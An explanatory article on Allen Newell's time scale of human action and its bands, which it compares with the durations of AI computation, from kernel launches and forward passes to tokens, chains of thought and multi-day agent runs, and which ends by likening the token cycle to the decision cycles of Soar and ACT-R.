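# Newell's time-scale bands of cognition applied to AI computation

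## Newell's time scale of human action

The time scale of human action is a table that sorts what people do by how long it takes. Allen Newell (1927–1992), an American computer scientist and psychologist, published it in his 1990 book *Unified Theories of Cognition*. The shortest entry is the activity of an organelle, a working part inside a cell, at about a ten-thousandth of a second. The longest entries last months. Newell grouped the rows into four bands (biological, cognitive, rational and social) and argued that each band needs its own kind of theory.

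Newell worked at Carnegie Mellon University and helped found both artificial intelligence and cognitive science, often in partnership with Herbert Simon. Newell (1992) wrote in *Précis of Unified theories of cognition* that psychology had accumulated many reliable findings and small theories, and needed larger theories that covered perception, thought and action together. His candidate was Soar, a computer program that models the human mind. The time scale was part of the groundwork, since any theory of the mind has to fit its mechanisms into the time that people take.

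Language models also compute in layers, from hardware operations that last a tiny fraction of a second to jobs that run for hours. Few authors have compared Newell's table with AI directly, so claims about which layer, if any, corresponds to a person thinking something over mostly rest on analogy. The strength of that analogy depends on why Newell divided his bands where he did.

### The table

The version below follows the one in psychologist John Anderson's *Spanning seven orders of magnitude* (2002), a paper on whether very brief mental events matter for education.

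| Scale (seconds) | Typical duration | System | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁷ | months | | Social |
| 10⁶ | weeks | | Social |
| 10⁵ | days | | Social |
| 10⁴ | hours | Task | Rational |
| 10³ | 10 minutes | Task | Rational |
| 10² | minutes | Task | Rational |
| 10¹ | 10 seconds | Unit task | Cognitive |
| 10⁰ | 1 second | Operations | Cognitive |
| 10⁻¹ | 100 milliseconds | Deliberate act | Cognitive |
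| 10⁻² | 10 milliseconds | Neural circuit | Biological |
| 10⁻³ | 1 millisecond | Neuron | Biological |
| 10⁻⁴ | 100 microseconds | Organelle | Biological |

Each row is ten times longer than the one below it, and each band covers three rows, so moving up a band multiplies the duration by about a thousand. The figures are orders of magnitude, so an entry of 100 milliseconds (ms) stands for anything between roughly 30 and 300 ms.

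Researchers still use the table and occasionally extend it. *Looking Back to the Future* (MacKenzie, 2026), a paper on software that adapts to its users, adds a historical band of years, decades and centuries above the others, following up a speculation in Newell's book.

### Why each level takes about ten times longer

The rows are based on system levels, an idea familiar from computer engineering. A system level is a layer of organisation that can be described in its own terms and whose parts are assemblies from the layer below. Atoms make up molecules, molecules make up organelles, and organelles make up neurons. *From Neurons to Culture* (West and Shaeen, 2022) gives computers as the clearest case. The hardware supports an operating system, the operating system supports applications, and someone can write an application without knowing how the circuits work.

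Newell thought that levels of this sort really exist. "A system level is a property of nature," he wrote, as quoted in Young and West's *Exploring the Reality of the Knowledge Level* (2018). The paper traces his confidence partly to Simon's parable of two watchmakers. One builds each watch in a single go and must start over whenever a customer interrupts, while the other builds stable sub-assemblies and loses little work. Simon argued that evolution should likewise favour building in stable stages. A band is a group of neighbouring levels that scientists can describe in one theoretical language, and a new band starts where that language is no longer adequate.

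The factor of ten arises because a new level does something that none of its parts can do alone, so it needs several parts acting on one another, usually more than once. If one part takes a millisecond to act, a few parts exchanging signals over several rounds will take about ten milliseconds. The same reasoning then applies to the new, larger unit. This is a rule of thumb, and the factor could be five at one step or twenty at another. West and Shaeen note that Newell regarded the framework as a whole as speculative, even though many of its pieces have good evidence behind them.

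In *Symbolic architectures for cognition*, Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird (1989) treat neurons as devices that work in about 1 ms and infer that neural circuits work in about 10 ms. At that speed, the brain can already use a pattern in one place to fetch information from another. Newell called any pattern that gives this access a "symbol", whether or not it resembles a word.

The deliberate act, one level up at about 100 ms, is the shortest event that Newell counted as cognitive. In a deliberate act, a person retrieves knowledge and uses it to choose one operation over another. Ludwig (2005), in *Psychologically Inspired Symbolic Cognitive Architectures*, gives the example of recalling the name of one's dog. Retrieving the name from memory and choosing "Baxter" as the answer takes around 100 ms. Saying or writing the name takes longer and belongs higher in the table.

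In Soar the relation between these two levels is explicit. Soar's long-term memory consists of if-then rules, called "productions", and when a rule fires, its contents become available for use. Each decision begins with rules firing, and the items they retrieve can trigger more rules, until nothing new is retrieved. Some of these items are preferences for or against particular operations. A fixed procedure then uses the preferences to choose what to do next. Newell and his co-authors estimate that a single production takes about 10 ms and the whole decision cycle about 100 ms.

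Operations, at around one second, are short sequences of deliberate acts. Ludwig's example is pushing a button. A unit task, at around ten seconds, is a piece of a larger task that a person can finish while ignoring the rest. Anderson reports that Stuart Card, Thomas Moran and Newell noticed in 1983 how strongly people tend to divide their work into unit tasks of less than a minute. Students solving an algebra equation, for instance, tend to treat each rewriting as a separate task.

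In the table, the factor of ten between levels reflects how the system is organised, and the starting duration reflects the speed of neurons. A system with the same organisation but faster parts would pass through the same levels in less time, so durations alone are not enough to compare a machine with a person.

### The real-time constraint

According to Ludwig's summary of Newell, cognitive behaviour becomes evident at about one second. By then a person can have taken in a simple question, drawn on what they know and started to respond. The neural circuits involved need about 10 ms for each step, so they have time for only about 100 steps. Newell called this limit the real-time constraint on cognition.

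The limit applies to serial steps, meaning steps that cannot start until the one before has finished. It does not restrict how many circuits work at the same time, and the brain has an enormous number of them. If people recognised a spoken word by comparing it with each word they know, one comparison per step, they would get through 100 words in a second. A vocabulary of 20,000 words would take them more than three minutes.

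Newell and colleagues argued that, because of the need to act in real time, the time it takes to reach an item in memory should stay roughly constant however much the memory holds. This rules out anything like the tape of a Turing machine, the textbook model of a computer, because the machine has to move past every cell between the current one and the one it needs. They preferred what they described as recognition memory, in which what a person is currently dealing with brings up whatever matches it.

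Bowdoin College's course notes on *Unified Theories of Cognition* point out that the speed of neurons and the speed at which people recognise objects together limit which algorithms the brain could be using. The notes add that this constraint loosens over longer time spans. Ten seconds allows 1,000 sequential circuit steps and ten minutes allows 60,000, enough for many different procedures to produce the same behaviour. According to the notes, this can be read as a strong argument for studying neuroscience, because that is where the constraints are, or against it, because the constraints fade before the interesting thinking begins.

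### What changes between bands

Scientists explain events in the biological band in terms of neurons, networks and activation. In the cognitive band, from about 100 ms to about 10 seconds, they speak instead of computation and choice. Behaviour in this band also reveals a good deal about the mind's architecture, meaning its fixed machinery as distinct from what a particular person knows.

The reason is that a short time limit leaves little choice of method. Newell and colleagues give the example of a task that a person must finish in 0.1 ms, which nobody can do, however simple the task is. In 100 ms, there is time for one basic operation, and there is probably only one way to do the task. In 100 seconds, there are several ways, and which one a person uses depends on what they know.

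The main illustration is a memory experiment by the psychologist Saul Sternberg. The subject sees a few items, such as H, P and Z, and then a probe such as Q, and has to say as quickly as possible whether the probe was among them. The response takes about 400 ms plus 40 ms for each item in the set, so 520 ms for three items. The extra time per item is the same whether or not the probe was in the set, although we would expect it to be shorter for probes in the set if people checked the items one by one and stopped at a match. It is also remarkably short, since people need more than 100 ms per letter to recite the alphabet silently.

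Forty milliseconds per item is too short for a separate deliberate act on each one. Soar must therefore make all the comparisons within a single decision cycle, using one to three productions per item. In Anderson's Act* architecture, a single production takes about 100 ms, so the effect has to come from activation spreading through memory. Sternberg's data do not distinguish between these accounts, or even between serial and parallel search. But each architecture allows very few ways of doing the task, which makes its predictions testable.

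In the rational band, which covers minutes and longer, Newell described people at the knowledge level, using only their goals and knowledge and not their internal processing. This relies on what he called the principle of rationality, that an agent will select an action if it knows the action will lead to one of its goals. Young and West illustrate how this level differs from the cognitive level with the example of answering a question. A person can answer because they know the answer, which is a knowledge-level explanation. How long they take depends on how their memory stores and retrieves things, which belongs to the cognitive level.

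At the knowledge level, an agent's rationality is limited because it does its best with what it knows, which may be wrong. Its goals also need not be conscious. West and Shaeen point out that one can describe a computer program at the knowledge level without mentioning the programming language, and such a description doesn't require assuming that the program is aware of wanting anything.

Newell expected the details of processing to matter less as people have more time, though Anderson argues that they still affect what students learn over many hours. Newell also thought that lower levels continue to have some effect on higher ones. In a well-designed computer the levels are "strong", meaning that one can predict what happens at a level from that level alone. Levels in nature are usually weaker, so events at a lower level can change what happens above it. Newell and colleagues mention slips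 of the tongue and perceptual illusions, which reveal effects of the architecture, and the effects of drugs and raised temperature, which come from still lower levels.

The social band is the least secure part of the scheme. Its three rows in the table list durations but no systems. Newell doubted that a group could count as a single body of knowledge with a single set of goals, because information moves so much more slowly between people than within one brain. In response, West and Shaeen cite Edwin Hutchins, who in 1995 described a navy ship whose crew collectively had all the knowledge needed to sail it, although no one member did. They accept that some groups can work as intelligent units, but think that many are only weak system levels that depend heavily on what their individual members know. This seems reasonable, since a ship's crew with drilled procedures is a much better candidate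 for an intelligent unit than a crowd is.

### From 100 to 50 milliseconds

Later researchers kept the deliberate act but shortened it. The Common Model of Cognition, which John Laird, Christian Lebiere and Paul Rosenbloom set out in 2017, collects the features on which the main cognitive architectures had converged. Its basic cycle lasts 50 ms. According to *Bridging Generative Networks with the Common Model of Cognition* (West, Eckler and colleagues, 2023), Newell had arrived at roughly 100 ms by scaling up from general principles of neural timing. The 50 ms figure has more direct support because it comes from models that reproduce human reaction times and from models of the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain where researchers believe actions are selected.

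A number like this still depends on the model it is used in. Newell and colleagues had warned that one cannot reason from such parameters alone, since even adding up the times of elementary operations assumes that they happen one after another. Both 50 ms and 100 ms fall in the same row of a table of powers of ten, but a person could make about twenty elementary choices in a second at 50 ms each, compared with ten at 100 ms.

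What a cycle does matters more than its exact length. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) describes the cycle in its simplest form as selecting a single deliberate act. Many processes can run in parallel while memory determines that act, but only one act is selected, so the cycle is a serial bottleneck. Newell and colleagues thought this bottleneck was useful because a system with many processes running independently at once needs a point at which it can prevent actions against its interests, and making decisions one at a time provides that control.

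### Correcting one word

Text editing, one of Anderson's examples of work that divides into unit tasks, shows how the levels fit together. Suppose a woman revising a long document on her computer comes across the word "recieve". The durations in this example come from the table and simple arithmetic, not from a timed experiment.

The revision takes her a few hours, and each page a few minutes. Both belong to the rational band, and her goals and knowledge explain most of what she does. She wants a clean text, and she knows English spelling. Correcting this word is a unit task of about ten seconds, during which she can forget about the rest of the page. The unit task consists of operations that take about a second each: she looks at the word, moves the pointer to it, selects two letters, types "ei" and checks the result.

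Each of these operations contains several deliberate acts. She judges that the word looks wrong. She settles on "ei". She decides to reach for the mouse when she could have used the arrow keys. The hand movement that follows takes time of its own, and Ludwig gives the standard formula for it, Fitts's law:

time = 100 ms × log₂(D/S + 0.5)

Here D is the distance to the target and S is its size. If the word is 2 cm wide and the pointer starts 15 cm away, then D/S + 0.5 is 8, the logarithm is 3, and the movement takes about 300 ms, three times as long as the 100 ms choice that started it.

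This may be why writers on Newell disagree slightly about which level such actions belong to. Anderson treats mouse movements and key presses as deliberate acts, which he measures in hundreds of milliseconds, while Ludwig puts pushing a button at the one-second level. Separating the choice from the movement that carries it out resolves most of the disagreement.

At shorter time scales, neural circuits fetch the correct spelling in steps of about 10 ms, and individual neurons fire in about 1 ms. Nobody would describe this activity as editing. At the longer time scales of the social band, she sends the document to colleagues, who argue about it for three weeks.

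### Two senses of "deliberate"

Newell's deliberate act is a single choice that draws on knowledge and takes a tenth of a second. It is deliberate because the person could have chosen otherwise had they known something different, even if they had no feeling of pondering. In ordinary English, to deliberate is to weigh options for longer, as a jury does, which can be called "extended deliberation".

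When the woman at her computer spends ten seconds fixing a word, she has time for about 100 deliberate acts, most of which she would not remember a minute later. If she then spends ten minutes wondering whether to cut the whole section, she is engaged in extended deliberation and has time for 6,000 deliberate acts, or 12,000 at the Common Model's faster rate.

Soar offers one account of how single acts of deliberation grow into extended deliberation when a single act is not enough. Sometimes the preferences that come up during a decision cycle do not determine a choice, because no option remains acceptable or because several look equally good. Newell and colleagues call this an impasse. Soar then creates a subgoal to find knowledge that would resolve the impasse, and spends further cycles on it. Those cycles can reach impasses of their own, which creates a stack of goals.

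Work can also move from a longer time scale to a shorter one. When Soar resolves an impasse, it stores a new production that links the original situation directly to the result, a process its designers call chunking. The next time a similar situation arises, one step can do what previously took many. Chunking may be how an experienced editor comes to see at once that a paragraph has to be cut, when a beginner would need several minutes of thought.

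Asking whether a system deliberates can therefore mean asking either whether it uses knowledge to make single choices or whether it weighs options over many steps. A system could do the first without doing the second. People who disagree about where an AI system deliberates may be answering different questions.

### The layers of a language model's work

Five terms cover the main levels of computation in a language model, from shortest to longest. A kernel is a small program that a graphics processor, the type of chip that runs most AI models, executes as one unit, and starting it is a kernel launch. A forward pass is one run of the input through all the layers of a network. A token is the word or word fragment that a model reads or writes as one unit. West and colleagues describe a chatbot as writing by repeatedly predicting the next token and adding it to the text. A chain of thought is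 the intermediate text that a model writes before its answer. An agent episode is one run of a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a file editor, in a loop until its task ends.

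## How long each layer of AI computation takes

AI computation ranges from a kernel launch, which takes about two microseconds (µs, millionths of a second), to a single mathematical proof that a team of AI agents worked on for eleven days in August 2026. This range covers more than eleven factors of ten, about as much as Newell's whole table, but it starts at a time roughly fifty times shorter than the organelle time scale in his bottom row.

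The durations in between depend heavily on the model, chip and software. The same small model can take less than 1 ms or almost 20 ms for a forward pass.

### One forward pass, step by step

Llama-3.2-1B is a small language model from Meta with 1.24 billion weights, the learned numbers that determine its output. In *Look Ma, No Bubbles!*, Spector, Juravsky and colleagues analysed how fast it writes a single text for a single user on an H100, an Nvidia graphics processor for data centres.

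In this situation the arithmetic is quick and most of the time goes on reading from memory. For every token, the chip has to fetch all the weights from its main memory. At two bytes each they come to 2.48 gigabytes, and the H100 can read 3.35 terabytes a second:

2.48 GB ÷ 3.35 TB/s ≈ 0.74 ms

If fetching weights were the only step that took time, the chip could complete about 1,350 passes a second. In practice it completes fewer, because software divides each pass into many kernels and the chip briefly stops fetching weights between them. In this example, each of the model's 16 layers needs seven kernels, which makes 112 for the whole pass.

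There are several reasons for these stalls. Launching a kernel costs about 2.1 µs, or about 1.3 µs with CUDA graphs, an Nvidia feature that submits a whole sequence of kernels together. A kernel also can't start until every part of the previous one has finished, so many of the chip's processors sit idle while the slowest ones catch up. Once it does start, it has to load its first weights before it can calculate anything. Spector and colleagues allow 5 µs per kernel for all of this, which they consider optimistic:

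112 × 5 µs = 0.56 ms

0.74 ms + 0.56 ms = 1.30 ms

At 1.30 ms per pass, the chip manages about 770 passes a second, and stalls account for more than 40% of the time.

Less optimised software is much slower. In *TaxBreak*, Vellaisamy, Tripathi and colleagues (2026) ran the same model on the same type of chip using PyTorch, a popular neural network library, in "eager" mode, which sends each small operation to the chip separately. Ten tokens took 188 ms, or about 19 ms each. Each token needed about 848 kernels instead of 112. Each launch took at least 4.7 µs from the host computer's request to the start of the kernel, so launches alone took about 4 ms per token. Much of the remaining time went on the software that prepares each launch.

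Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, need even more kernels because the routing breaks the work into small pieces. OLMoE-1B/7B uses about as many weights per token as Llama-3.2-1B, but it needed about 9,300 kernels and more than 200 ms per token. That time puts it in the same row of Newell's table as the deliberate act. The match is a coincidence that depends on inefficient software, and a faster program would move the same model to a different row.

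### Passes without kernel boundaries

Engineers can also remove the boundaries between kernels. Spector and colleagues wrote a "megakernel", a single kernel that carries out the entire forward pass. Each of the chip's processors works through a list of instructions prepared in advance. Counters in memory record which results are ready, so an instruction waits only for the results it needs. It can also begin loading its weights while the previous instruction is finishing. The megakernel completes a pass in just under 1 ms on an H100 and less than 0.68 ms on the newer B200.

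Even with a megakernel, which removes the launches, calculation takes only about 200 of the roughly 600 µs on the B200. Storing and reloading intermediate results takes about 250 µs. Each instruction still depends on the one before it, so it has to wait for those results to arrive.

The approach also works outside demonstrations. Cohere's *Inside the megakernel serving engine for North Mini Code* (2026) describes a complete system that serves many users at once and lets the model call tools. North Mini Code has 30 billion weights and uses 3.3 billion of them for each token. On one H100, Cohere's megakernel generates 292 tokens a second for a single user, compared with 185 for vLLM, a widely used serving program. Memory speed limits the rate to about 470 tokens a second. Cohere found no measurable loss of accuracy.

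The developer phanerozoic's *model-as-a-kernel* runs a whole generation, from processing the prompt to generating the last token, in one kernel launch. With this method, SmolLM2-135M, a very small model, generated 805 tokens a second, compared with 39 in eager mode, which needs roughly 180 launches per token.

Such changes could alter the model's output, because computers round their numbers and the order of the additions can affect the last digits. But when phanerozoic's program runs with a separate launch for every phase of the computation, its results are still identical down to the last bit. The program chose the same most likely token as the standard software in 93 to 96 of 96 positions, which is about as often as two of the standard software's own methods agree with each other.

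A model can therefore write the same 128 tokens with about 23,000 kernel launches or with one. This is a good reason not to look for cognition at the kernel launch, and none of the main views about where an AI system deliberates places it there. Newell's levels are different, since neural circuits could not work as before without their neurons. The argument about launches applies only to the boundaries between kernels, because the calculations inside them still have to happen.

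### From passes to tokens

When a language model writes one token at a time, each token takes as long as one forward pass. Each pass produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the software must pick a token before the next pass can begin. Reading takes less time per token because the whole prompt is available from the start. In Vellaisamy and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.2-1B read a 512-token prompt in a single pass of 22 ms, then took about 19 ms for each token it wrote.

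In 2026, reported speeds for a single user ranged from about 40 to about 17,000 tokens a second. VentureBeat (2026) reported that Kimi K2.6, a trillion-parameter model from Moonshot AI, ran at 981 tokens a second on Cerebras's dinner-plate-sized chips. That was 23 times its speed at the median provider, which implies a median of about 43.

Graphics processors have reached similar speeds. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.5-Pro-UltraSpeed* (2026) describes another trillion-parameter model generating more than 1,000 tokens per second on one machine with eight graphics processors. EconoTimes' *Same-Rack Test Records 848 Tokens per Second for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* (2026) reports that 848 was the speed for a single agent on Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 graphics processors. A test on the same rack about a month earlier reached 596, and a separate test of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with different software reached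 1,205.

The fastest figure, 17,000 tokens a second, comes from Taalas, a start-up whose HC1 chip has one model, Llama 3.1 8B, built permanently into the hardware. *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second* (Willison, 2026) notes that the chip stores each of the model's weights in only 3 or 6 bits. This compression clearly makes the answers worse, according to kaitchup's *Taalas HC1*, a newsletter post by a contractor for the company. The post reports about 2,000 tokens a second for the same model on Cerebras hardware and about 600 on chips from Groq, another specialist manufacturer.

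| Model | Hardware | Tokens per second | Time per token | Time for 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | Median provider | 43 | 23 ms | 4 minutes |
| North Mini Code | One H100 | 292 | 3.4 ms | 34 seconds |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | GB300 NVL72 | 848 | 1.2 ms | 12 seconds |
| Kimi K2.6 | Cerebras | 981 | 1.0 ms | 10 seconds |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | Eight graphics processors | 1,000 | 1.0 ms | 10 seconds |
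| Llama 3.1 8B | Cerebras | 2,000 | 0.5 ms | 5 seconds |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Taalas HC1 | 17,000 | 59 µs | 0.6 seconds |

The last two columns are calculated from the speed. The time per token is one second divided by the speed, and the time for a fairly long chain of thought is 10,000 times that. Nobody timed these chains, and the calculation ignores the time to read the question, any queue for the hardware, and the usual slowdown as the text gets longer.

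The 0.6-second figure also comes from a small model from 2024, which could not solve problems that take a leading model 10,000 tokens. Kimi K2.6 allows a fairer comparison because the same model runs at two speeds. It generates a 10,000-token chain in about four minutes at the median provider, which falls in Newell's rational band, and in about ten seconds on Cerebras, which is the length of a unit task.

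VentureBeat reports how long Kimi K2.6 took to complete a typical coding request with 10,000 tokens of input, some reasoning and 500 tokens of output. It took 5.6 seconds on Cerebras and 163.7 seconds on Moonshot's own service.

### When a pass and a token come apart

Some of the fastest systems can produce several tokens per pass. In speculative decoding, a small "draft" model guesses the next several tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in a single pass. It can do this because, as with a prompt, all the tokens are already there. It keeps the guesses before the first one it rejects. According to Xiaomi, this method of accepting and rejecting guesses does not reduce the quality of the text.

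If the large model accepts three guessed tokens and adds one of its own, one pass produces four tokens. At 1,000 tokens a second, the average time per token is then 1 ms, but each cycle of guessing and checking takes 4 ms. MiMo-V2.5-Pro and the Cerebras version of Kimi K2.6 use speculative decoding, so their times per token in the table are averages, and each pass probably takes longer.

The drafting is normally serial too, since the small model writes its guesses one after another. Xiaomi avoids this with a draft model that starts from a block of blank positions and fills them all in one pass. Diffusion language models apply a related idea to the main model, starting with a block of blanks or random tokens and improving many positions at once over multiple passes. A model that completed 256 tokens in 32 passes would average eight tokens per pass, but no single pass would have produced any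 particular eight of them, so the time per token would only measure the model's average speed.

Batching also breaks the match. Reading the weights takes so long that it makes sense to use them for several users each time the chip fetches them. When Vellaisamy and colleagues increased the number of simultaneous texts from 1 to 16, each pass took only 1.3 times as long, and total output rose from 53 to 634 tokens a second. That averages one token every 1.6 ms across the batch, but each text gained a token only about every 25 ms.

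Processing several texts in one pass does not have to affect what the model writes. In phanerozoic's tests, throughput was 1,673 tokens a second for 16 texts together and 256 for one text alone, and the model's scores for every possible next token were identical. Cerebras instead runs different users' tokens through different layers of the model at the same time. In both arrangements, a machine's total output is a poor guide to how long any one chain of thought takes.

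### How long agents run

An agent's running time includes both generating tokens and waiting for tools, for instance while a program runs or a web page loads. Sometimes the agent also waits for a person to approve its next step.

The best data on ordinary use come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reports how long turns last in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A turn runs from when the model starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and changed little over several months. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat.

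These figures measure how long the machine runs, while estimates from the evaluator METR measure how long a task would take a person. They are also often shorter than a whole agent episode, because a task can take several turns. A turn can get shorter even when the work stays the same. For example, Anthropic says it sells a mode of one of its models that writes 2.5 times faster than normal.

Other agents run for a day or longer. Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes an agent that had 24 hours to grow a small phone-app business. It made 1,129 tool calls, an average of one every 77 seconds. Its prompts totaled 320.7 million tokens, or about 284,000 per call. Most of these tokens were presumably repeats, since an agent's harness usually resends the episode's history to the model at each step.

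Long episodes can contain little computation. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports a second experiment in which seven agents ran for 72 hours each. Almost all of them spent most of that time in pauses they had set themselves, and one pause lasted more than 40 hours. A person's brain keeps processing a project during sleep, but a language model performs no forward passes for an agent while it is paused.

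A user's agents can run for more than 24 hours in total per day, because the total adds up the hours of agents working in parallel. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work, found that more than 10% of users manage three or more agents at the same time at some point each week. According to 爱范儿's *你的Codex 可能只解锁了1%，大神让它一天肝71小时* (2026), a Chinese news article about the study, users at the 99th percentile average more than 60 hours of agent running time a day.

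Anthropic had dozens of copies of its model Claude spend eleven days writing a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, the run began in the early hours of August 7 and reached the final theorem on August 17. People occasionally commented on priorities but wrote none of the mathematics.

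Together, the agents produced about six billion tokens, or around 6,300 a second. One agent writing 43 tokens a second would have needed more than four years to produce that many. The team also proved about 30,300 theorems, or one every 31 seconds. If 40 agents were working at a time, each theorem took one agent about 20 minutes. That is within the range of Claude Code's longer turns, so much of this run may have consisted of tasks of a familiar length, many of them running at once and each building on earlier ones.

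### The AI layers beside Newell's

The table below matches AI durations to Newell's time scale by clock time alone, putting each in the row for the nearest power of ten. Some durations are measured, and others come from the calculations above. Neither Newell nor the researchers who measured these systems proposed this matching.

| Scale (seconds) | In a person | In an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | Weeks (social band) | Proof of Fermat's Last Theorem by a team of agents, 11 days |
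| 10⁵ | Days (social band) | Business agents, 24 and 72 hours |
| 10⁴ | Hours: task | |
| 10³ | 10 minutes: task | Claude Code turn at the 99.9th percentile, 45 minutes |
| 10² | Minutes: task | Median Claude Code turn, 45 seconds; 10,000 tokens from Kimi K2.6 at the median provider, 4 minutes |
| 10¹ | Unit task | 10,000 tokens from Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras, 10 seconds |
| 10⁰ | Operations | 10,000 tokens from Llama 3.1 8B on the HC1, 0.6 seconds |
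| 10⁻¹ | Deliberate act | One token from OLMoE-1B/7B in eager mode, over 200 ms |
| 10⁻² | Neural circuit | One token from Kimi K2.6 at the median provider, 23 ms |
| 10⁻³ | Neuron | One pass of Llama-3.2-1B as a megakernel, just under 1 ms |
| 10⁻⁴ | Organelle | One token from Llama 3.1 8B on the HC1, 59 µs |
| 10⁻⁵ | | One of the 112 kernels in a pass of Llama-3.2-1B, including its stall, 12 µs |
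| 10⁻⁶ | | One kernel launch, 2.1 µs |

A single layer of AI computation can fall almost anywhere within a wide range of time scales, whereas each of Newell's levels has its own place in his column. A token appears in the rows for the organelle, the neural circuit and the deliberate act, and a chain of thought of fixed length also appears in three rows.

The layers are also unevenly spaced in time. In the worked example, a kernel with its stall takes about six times as long as a launch, and a pass takes 112 times as long as a kernel. A token takes as long as a pass, and a 10,000-token chain takes 10,000 times as long as a token. A turn can be shorter than a chain, even though it may contain several chains of thought as well as tool calls. The median Claude Code turn takes 45 seconds, which is less than one 10,000-token chain from Kimi K2.6 takes at the median provider.

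Newell's factor of ten came from the way levels form out of interacting parts, but the AI ratios have more varied causes. Engineers decide how many layers a model has and how many kernels each one uses. The length of a chain of thought depends on the question and on how the company trained the model, and an agent's running time may depend mostly on when someone tells it to stop.

For this reason, you can't find the AI counterpart of the deliberate act by taking the fastest component's time and multiplying by ten until you reach 100 ms. Looking for whatever takes 100 ms doesn't help much either, because the number of tokens written in that time varies so much between systems. In 100 ms, Kimi K2.6 writes about four tokens at the median provider and nearly 100 on Cerebras, while Llama 3.1 8B writes 1,700 on the HC1.

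## The view that each forward pass or token is a deliberate act

Clock time does not identify an AI counterpart of the deliberate act, so the alternative is to look for a layer with the same function. A deliberate act uses knowledge to choose one operation over another, and the shortest layers of a language model's work that could plausibly do this are the forward pass and the token.

This view has two versions. On the pass view, the thinking is the computation through the network's layers in a single pass. On the cycle view, the unit is everything that happens from one token to the next: the model reads the text so far, the software selects one token, and that token is added to the text for the next pass. Hardly anyone has argued for either version in Newell's terms. The closest work compares language models with production systems, the family of if-then programs that includes Soar.

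### Inside one pass

Most language models are transformers. In a transformer, each token in the text has its own list of numbers, which researchers call its residual stream. A layer does not replace these numbers. It reads them, computes something and adds the result. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the formula, which in words is:

state after a layer = state before it + what the layer computes from that state

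The final state is the starting numbers plus the contributions of all the layers, so information from an early layer can survive to the end.

Chandra Sripada, a philosopher and psychiatrist at the University of Michigan, argued on the podcast Mindscape in August 2026 that this makes a transformer much like a production system. The residual stream acts as the shared memory, and the layers contain the if-then rules that respond to patterns in it.

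Attention is the part of a layer that brings in information from other tokens. The layer computes a "query" from the current token's numbers, and a "key" and a "value" from those of each earlier token. The better a key matches the query, the more of the corresponding value the layer adds to the current token's stream. This amounts to a rule of the form "if this pattern is present, add that information", but one that can apply to varying degrees. The rest of the layer works the same way, except that the patterns and additions come from the model's weights instead of other tokens.

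Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues worked this comparison out in full in *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024). They wrote programs made of if-then rules, called productions, and a compiler that turns the programs into the weights of a modified transformer. Each layer corresponds to one production. Matching queries with keys tests the production's condition, and the values carry out its action. The network can learn a pattern from one example. After seeing "the program was translated by a compiler" paired with "translated (a compiler, the program)", it should turn "my big dog was chased by a small black cat" into "chased (a small black cat, my big dog)".

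This demonstrates what a transformer can compute. Smolensky and colleagues designed the weights instead of training them, so, as they stress, it doesn't show that trained models work this way.

Sripada's laboratory has some evidence from Gemma 2B, a small trained model from Google. The researchers adapted the Stroop task, which sets a habit against a rule, for instance by asking people to name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. They told the model that a crayon was red and had it complete a statement of the crayon's colour. The habitual answer is "red". They then added a rule that swapped red and blue, which made "blue" correct.

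According to Sripada, the habit and the rule worked through different pathways in the network, and the model showed several effects that psychologists have found in people. For example, a very long rule made the model perform worse specifically when the rule and the habit conflicted. Since the answer is one short word, the network has to resolve that conflict within a single forward pass. This fits Newell's sense of "deliberate" well, because a different rule would have produced a different answer.

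However, a forward pass does only the retrieval in a deliberate act, and the selection comes afterwards. Layers add information gradually, and the pass ends with probabilities, perhaps 60% for "blue" and 30% for "red". In a production system, a rule either fires or doesn't. West and colleagues give the example of an agent that sees what could be a large dog or a small bear. It either approaches or keeps away, rather than doing a mixture of the two. A language model commits in this way only when the software picks a token.

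### The token cycle beside Soar and ACT-R

The cycle view includes the selection, so it allows a closer comparison with the programs that cognitive scientists use to model deliberate acts. The two best known are Soar and ACT-R, the successor to Anderson's Act*. Laird (2022) says in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* that both are built around a "primitive unit of conditional deliberate action".

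In ACT-R, this unit is a single rule. Working memory is a fixed set of small stores called buffers, and in each cycle ACT-R finds the rules whose conditions match their contents. It then fires the matching rule with the highest utility, a learned estimate of how useful the rule will be. In Soar, the unit is an operator, which takes several rules to propose, evaluate and apply.

The Soar and ACT-R columns below mostly follow Laird. The last column extends his comparison to language models that write one token at a time.

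| | Soar | ACT-R | Token cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Working memory of any size | Fixed set of buffers | The text so far |
| Retrieving knowledge | Rules fire in parallel until nothing new appears | All matching rules become candidates | Many graded rules apply in parallel, layer by layer |
| Basis for choice | Preferences | Utility | Probability |
| What the system selects | One operator | One rule | One token |
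| Result | Adds or removes items in working memory | Changes a buffer or sends a request to another module | Adds one token to the text |
| If no choice is clear | Impasse and subgoal | Waits if no rule matches | Selects a token anyway |

Each of the three cycles brings in a lot of knowledge in parallel, makes one choice, and changes the memory from which the next cycle starts.

A simple routine outside the network picks each token, and the model's knowledge affects the outcome through probabilities. Soar works in much the same way, with a fixed routine that makes the choice and knowledge that affects it through preferences. This similarity counts against the objection that the network doesn't really choose because the routine is outside it.

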